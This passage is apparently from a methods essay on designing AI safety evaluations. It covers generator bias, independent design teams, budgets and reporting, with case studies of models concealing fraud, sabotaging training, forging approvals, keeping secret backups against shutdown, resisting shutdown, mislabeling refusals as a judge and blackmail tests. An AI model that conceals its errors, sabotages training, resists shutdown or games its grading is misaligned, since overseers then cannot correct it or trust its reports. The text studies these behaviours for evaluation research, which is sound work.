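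The characteristic differences between model families appeared across all seven topics, and therefore in scenarios from both generators. But only one generator wrote the scenarios for each topic, so the study cannot separate the effect of the generator from the effect of the topic. In a full swap, both generators would have written scenarios for every topic.

The researchers did fully replace the model that played the user. They mainly found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, on a 10-point scale, at holding back advice when a user wants to be heard. When they repeated the comparison with simulated users from three model families, the drop ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on how one model plays a distressed person, although its size does.

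This agreement makes one generator's peculiarities an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against errors that the generators share. Claude and GPT models learned from much of the same public text, so they may write grieving users who say and want the same things. If both tend to write users who only want sympathy, their scenarios will not show how a model treats users who need practical help.

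The scoring also had a common source, a rubric with nine dimensions that Huang and colleagues wrote before any scoring began. One dimension was restraint in giving advice. If its definition penalizes advice that a user would have welcomed, it will do so whichever model wrote the scenario. A model later added four dimensions to a shortened version of the rubric, and the drop persisted. But this process never reworded an existing definition, so it could not have corrected a mistake in the definition of restraint.

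The researchers also applied the rubric to 74 real conversations between people. Scores from three other judge models correlated with the main judge's at 0.75 to 0.85, but the judges' combined scores correlated with the participants' own ratings at only about 0.40. Agreement among judges is limited evidence because their errors often overlap. People gave the support in these conversations, so the check could not show whether GPT-5 would hold back advice from a real person.

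### Scenarios from real records

All the remedies so far still rely on a model to come up with what might happen. Real records can supply this instead. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi propose drawing test tasks from a database of more than ten million court records. Their method finds illegal acts in US federal cases, rewrites them as neutral requests of the kind a real offender might make, and uses several judges to check that the harmful intent remains. Because court cases describe what people actually did, they can contain schemes that no model would have generated.

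Some evidence suggests that it helps to have people choose the subjects the model writes about. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o problems that students had identified and asked for new solutions, diversity rose from 0.679 to 0.739. In the 2024 comparison, model-written questions were also closer to human-written ones when the model was given topics taken from the human-written questions.

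Records have their own shared error, because something determines which events enter them. If *p* is how common a type of event is and *s* is the chance that such an event gets recorded, then its share of the records is

*p* × *s* / (sum of *p* × *s* over all types)

If 90% of hidden mistakes are trivial and 10% are serious, and 1% of the trivial ones and 50% of the serious ones are recorded, then serious mistakes will make up 0.05/0.059, or about 85%, of the records. Researchers who know the recording rate *s* for each type can correct for this by weighting the types differently, but weighting can't restore a type that is never recorded.

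Court records contain acts that somebody detected and took to court. They are a good source of fraud cases, but a poor source of small concealments that nobody noticed or failures peculiar to AI systems, such as inventing a test result. Transcripts that people post online overrepresent behavior striking enough to share.

Usage logs are closer to ordinary use, but researchers usually filter them. Jiang and colleagues took requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept only English, non-toxic, single-message requests of 15 to 200 characters. This filter made sense for studying creative answers, but a suite about hidden mistakes built from the same selection would have no long tasks in which an assistant could make an error early and conceal it later. The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the requests and had ambiguous ones revised. Each of these steps,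 like rewriting court cases, gives a model some influence over the scenarios again.

Using two kinds of record with different filters partly solves the problem. If a model conceals mistakes in scenarios from both court cases and everyday logs, neither filter alone can easily explain the result, although the scoring rule could still be wrong in both.

| Remedy | Shared error it can remove | Shared error it leaves |
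|---|---|---|
| Long lists, planned directions, draft and revise | Repetition of the model's favorite scenarios | Situations and measures the model never proposes |
| A different persona for each session | A common starting point | The same measure and scoring rule in different settings |
| Several generator models | Habits of one model or company | Habits common to current models, and errors in a shared rubric |
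| Real records | The generator's assumptions about where the behavior occurs | Bias in what gets recorded and kept, and errors in scoring |

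## Adding human teams and reporting the result

These remedies leave errors in definitions and scoring rules. Separate human teams can address those errors, because a mistake by one team affects only that team's part of the suite. A generator can then write far more versions of each test than a team would have time to write.

### From one question to several designs

The coordinator sends every team the same neutral question, as in the five-hypothesis project. If the topic is hidden mistakes, the question might be how an AI assistant treats its own errors when it reports on its work. The teams also learn which model they will test and how much they can spend. They get no example transcripts, draft rubrics or earlier results, because these could lead all the teams to similar designs.

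Before seeing any other team's work, each team submits its definition of the behavior, its seeds, its scoring rule and what result would count against the hypothesis. A generator then expands each design into variants, 500 in this example. The designs and rates below are invented.

| Team | Situation | What counts as concealment | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user asks whether anything went wrong | A false or evasive answer | 22% |
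| B | The user never asks | A final report that omits an error the assistant had noticed | 35% |
| C | The assistant can edit the log of its own actions | An altered or deleted entry | 14% |
| D | The assistant hands its work to a colleague | A handover note that doesn't let a human reader find the error | 31% |

A terse but honest model might look bad to teams A and D, but it would have no trouble with team C's test.

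Each team reads a sample of its variants before anyone runs them and rejects those that no longer carry out its design. At least two generators should each write part of every team's suite. A single generator's tendencies would affect all four results, while giving each team its own generator would make it impossible to separate the team's effect from the generator's.

The coordinator reports each team's rate before pooling them, because the average here, 25.5%, doesn't show that this model leaves errors out of reports much more often than it tampers with logs. The coordinator can also apply one team's scoring rule to another team's transcripts. If the rules of teams A and B score the same transcripts differently, at least part of the gap between their rates comes from how they define concealment. The teams should read one another's designs only after this, to avoid the kind of copying that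 Gao and Xiao saw among AI analysts, and the coordinator should report any revised results separately.

### Dividing the budget

Because a team costs far more than a variant, it is tempting to recruit one team and generate a huge suite. Suppose a study has *k* teams with *m* variants each, a team costs *T* and a variant costs *c*. The total cost is *k*(*T* + *cm*). If *V* is the variance within a team's design and *B* is the variance between teams, the variance of the overall average is (*B* + *V*/*m*)/*k*. Multiplying the two gives

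cost × variance = (*T* + *cm*)(*B* + *V*/*m*)

The number of teams cancels out, so the best number of variants per team is the same for any budget. The product is smallest when

*m* = √((*T*/*c*) × (*V*/*B*))

With made-up costs of $20,000 per team and $2 per variant, and the earlier example's standard deviations of 50 and 10 points, this gives √(10,000 × 25) = 500.

| Plan | Cost | Standard error (points) |
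|---|---|---|
| 1 team, 40,000 variants | $100,000 | 10.0 |
| 4 teams, 50 variants each | $80,400 | 6.1 |
| 4 teams, 500 variants each | $84,000 | 5.1 |
| 4 teams, 2,000 variants each | $96,000 | 5.0 |
| 8 teams, 500 variants each | $168,000 | 3.6 |

The exact number of variants per team doesn't matter much. Reaching the same precision with anywhere from 125 to 2,000 costs at most about 10% more than with 500. A wrong guess about *B* also adds little to the cost. If the standard deviation between teams were really 20 points, the best number would be 250, but using 500 would cost only about 1% more.

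*B* matters much more in deciding whether to recruit several teams. If teams' results differed by a standard deviation of only 1 point, a single team with 5,000 variants would cost $30,000 and give a standard error of about 1.2 points. Researchers can't know that the results differ this little until several teams have tested the same hypothesis, so a first round with three or four teams is useful even if later studies need only one.

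Four teams still give a wide interval. If researchers estimate the standard error from the four teams' results, they have to multiply it by 3.18 to get the margin of a 95% interval, so a standard error of 5.1 points means a margin of about 16 points. With eight teams, the multiplier falls to 2.36 and the margin to about 9 points.

The formula is for estimating an average rate. For showing that a behavior can occur, the money is better spent searching for one clear case and checking it carefully.

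### What nearby variants add

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) show what researchers can learn by running many versions of one design. They wrote simulated workplaces, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts until they found clear misbehavior. They then ran each main scenario 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models.

In one scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent on his laptop to send investors a payout figure that leaves out $35,000 he has paid himself. In the main transcript, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and later removed the payment from a company file, without mentioning fraud. Other runs of the same scenario show that GPT-5.5 can recognize this fraud, which a reader of the main transcript alone might doubt. In one, it recognized that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. In another, it sent the notices, discovered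 the problem and then warned the investors from the founder's laptop, after he had told it to stop. That run exposed a second kind of failure, in which the model defies the user to counter the fraud.

Changing the seed can change the rate. In another scenario, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic finds evidence that the company has overstated a safety result, and the company's leaders tell it to drop the matter. Early versions gave a human colleague a more active part, and Claude Opus 4.5 leaked information more often in those than in the final version, where it leaked nothing in 20 runs.

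The scoring rule contributed to that zero because it counted only leaks by the model itself. In the case study that Lynch and colleagues describe at length, Opus 4.5 gave an employee evidence and helped her word a message to outside researchers. The rule would not have counted this as a leak, and Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated judge for such coaching. Another team might have defined leaking as getting the information out by any route and found a higher rate in the same transcripts.

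The researchers' error bars cover only the variation expected from rerunning the same scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%. Ten of the other 11 models never did so, but the researchers had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They caution that a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version of the scenario most likely to lead it to sabotage training.

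They also found Gemini 3.1 Pro acting covertly in quite different jobs. As a cybersecurity agent, it forged a manager's approval, and as a programming agent facing shutdown, it kept a secret backup of its memory. These cases are more informative than further runs of the training scenario because they count against any explanation that applies only to AI research. But the same group wrote all the scenarios and used the same auditing tool, so these cases don't replace scenarios designed by another team.

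The most controlled variants tested models as judges. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, and asked judges whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its answers when it was told that the correct label would help train future models not to refuse, and in 3.3% when it was told that the "compliant" label would do so instead.

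If four design teams used that judge with that sentence in its prompt, all four results could share the error. Four judges from other companies were wrong in 1.1% to 14.4% of their answers under the first prompt. However, the researchers chose refusals on issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so those judges might do worse on other topics. The measured error rate for Opus 4.8 was 50.0% until the researchers let it reason for longer, because the earlier length limit had cut off some answers before they reached a label.

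### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, despite instructions to allow it. With the same instruction, Claude, Gemini and Grok models allowed it every time.

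One possible explanation was that some models try to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, suspected instead that the instructions were unclear, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the problems it had also been told to solve. The team rebuilt the test for *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

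| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

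The DeepMind team used a stricter scoring rule than Palisade. It counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. A model that looked at the shutdown script and then obeyed would fail DeepMind's test but pass Palisade's. The 7% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Many of its other actions were attempts to submit answers early or save its work.

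The experiment is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused much of the resistance in this test. Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. In the DeepMind team's version of the test, Palisade's wording also worked less well than the team's own. The two groups' results therefore conflict less than they first seem to.

An outside replication supports this. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week research program reran Palisade's code on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with prompts modeled on DeepMind's, though zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Palisade's own results for the same model and condition also differed widely between versions of the test, from 1 in 100 in its first count to 23.4% by the time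 of the replication. The later version put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, and other details may have changed too.

Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about what full compliance shows. One argued that a model might recognize that staying on would help with almost any goal, but still give more weight to an explicit order. Compliance would then not show that the reasoning was absent. A defender of the post's conclusion replied that a goal is much less worrying if a sentence in the prompt can override it than if the model brings it to every task. Repeating the math test would not settle this, because both sides already accept the numbers.

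The DeepMind team knew Palisade's result and rebuilt its test from published transcripts, so its design was not independent in the way the crowdsourced projects' designs were. The team's variants were valuable because they tested a rival explanation, which is the kind of diversity Schupbach recommends. In a combined study, each team would have stated beforehand whether obeying a clear order counts as evidence against self-preservation. Another team might have left out the math problems and tested, for example, whether an agent that maintains a server arranges for its own program to restart.

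### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal tests on the other's public models. To test for scheming, OpenAI (2025) ran 13 agent scenarios, designed with the AI safety group Apollo Research, 100 times each. In one, the agent can get access to a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that breaking the promise would lead to a much better outcome. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming overall. Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning enabled than without it, and o4-mini did similarly poorly.

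Anthropic's tests covered a different range of behaviors. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic also found o3 better aligned than Opus 4, while o4-mini often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model. o3 did well in both companies' tests, which is more convincing than the same result from two suites by one company. The results for o4-mini and Opus 4 were less consistent. But neither company was aiming for an exact comparison, and they did not start from a common hypothesis.

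OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, which should have made its models look worse, but there was almost no difference between the companies' models. Perhaps the scenarios worked equally well on all of them, or developing them this way hid a real advantage for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's automated grader also made mistakes. In one test of whether users could talk models out of their safeguards, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for these mistakes.

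The exchange also gave OpenAI ideas for tests outside its usual priorities, including whistleblowing and a category called "bizarre behavior". Anthropic likewise concluded that no research team could explore every useful test design alone.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees' ordinary use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, then used the findings to build new tests and improve its monitoring. Like scenarios from an independent design team, ordinary use had the advantage of not relying on the assumptions behind the existing tests.

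Reusing a famous scenario is a poor substitute for a new one. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a very small rerun of Anthropic's published blackmail test, in which a model can use a compromising email to avoid being shut down. The models refused cleanly under standard prompting. When a prompt made them spell out the consequences for everyone involved, many answers reached the length limit before the refusal was complete, so the scoring counted them as hedges. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios.

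Part of the problem may be that models recognize when they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment on the original blackmail scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Teams in a combined study should therefore keep their scenarios private at least until they have run them.

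### Teams that consult the same AI models

Human teams now often use language models to think through problems. If four teams each ask the same chatbot how an assistant might hide its mistakes, they could all produce versions of the same design.

Research on writing suggests that this is a real risk. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. The effect may differ for test designs, because a team has more time and expert knowledge. But a coordinator who reads the designs one at a time could easily miss a loss of variety, since each design might look better than it would have without the model's help.

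Even partial dependence between teams would make the estimate much less precise. Suppose half the variance between teams in the budget example came from a shared source, such as advice from one model. Four teams would then be worth 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones, and the standard error would be 8.0 points instead of 5.1. Adding more teams could not bring it below 7.1 points. Some dependence is normal even without AI, as among Landy's teams.

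A team's independence depends most on the stage at which it uses a model. A team loses little by having a model write the code for a simulated log file. If the model also proposes altered logs as the measure of concealment, several teams may adopt the same measure. Teams can reduce this risk by writing their definition, measure and scoring rule unaided, and using models only afterwards. The fitness-product experiment supports this order, because people and separate GPT-4o sessions differed mainly in their first ideas.

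A coordinator can't easily enforce such a rule, so each team should disclose:

- which models it used, at what stage and with which prompts
- whether a model suggested the definition, the situations, the measure or the scoring rule
- which published tests of the behavior its members had read or worked on
- any contact with other teams about the project

With enough teams, the coordinator could randomly assign half of them to work unaided until they had filed their designs, then count the different measures in each half. With four or eight teams, this comparison would reveal only a very large effect.

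### What to report

Readers need more than published code to check a result. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or records of individual runs needed to reproduce the results. The code for a generated test suite could likewise show how the generator writes scenarios, but not which ones the researchers discarded or how the judge scored the rest.

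| Report | Details |
|---|---|
| Type of conclusion | Whether the behavior can occur, its rate, a comparison between models or a general disposition |
| Teams | How many there were, how the coordinator recruited them and what they received |
| Designs | Each team's definition, seeds and scoring rule, with the date of filing |
| Outside influences | The disclosures about AI assistance, earlier tests and contact between teams |
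| Search and tuning | Which target models the teams used in trials, and how many versions they tried |
| Generation | The generators, the number of base scenarios, and the variants written, rejected and run |
| Scoring | The judges, their full prompts, agreement with human raters, and any missing or cut-off answers |
| Results | Each team's rate first, then the average, its interval and the spread between teams |
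| Common features | Anything that every design had in common, such as simulated users or one judge |

The invented study of hidden mistakes shows how much the wording of a claim can matter. This version is too strong:

> Across 2,000 diverse scenarios, the model hides its mistakes 25.5% of the time (95% confidence interval: 23.6% to 27.4%).

Its interval treats all 2,000 variants as independent, and "hides its mistakes" suggests a rate in ordinary use. A correct version calculates the interval from the four teams' rates:

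Four teams that had not seen one another's work each designed a test of how the model treats its own errors. The model concealed errors in 22%, 35%, 14% and 31% of their variants. The average was 25.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 40% for the average over designs by similar teams. All four tests used simulated workplaces and the same two generators, and the interval does not account for any bias that these may have introduced into every test. The figures do not estimate how often the model conceals errors in ordinary use.
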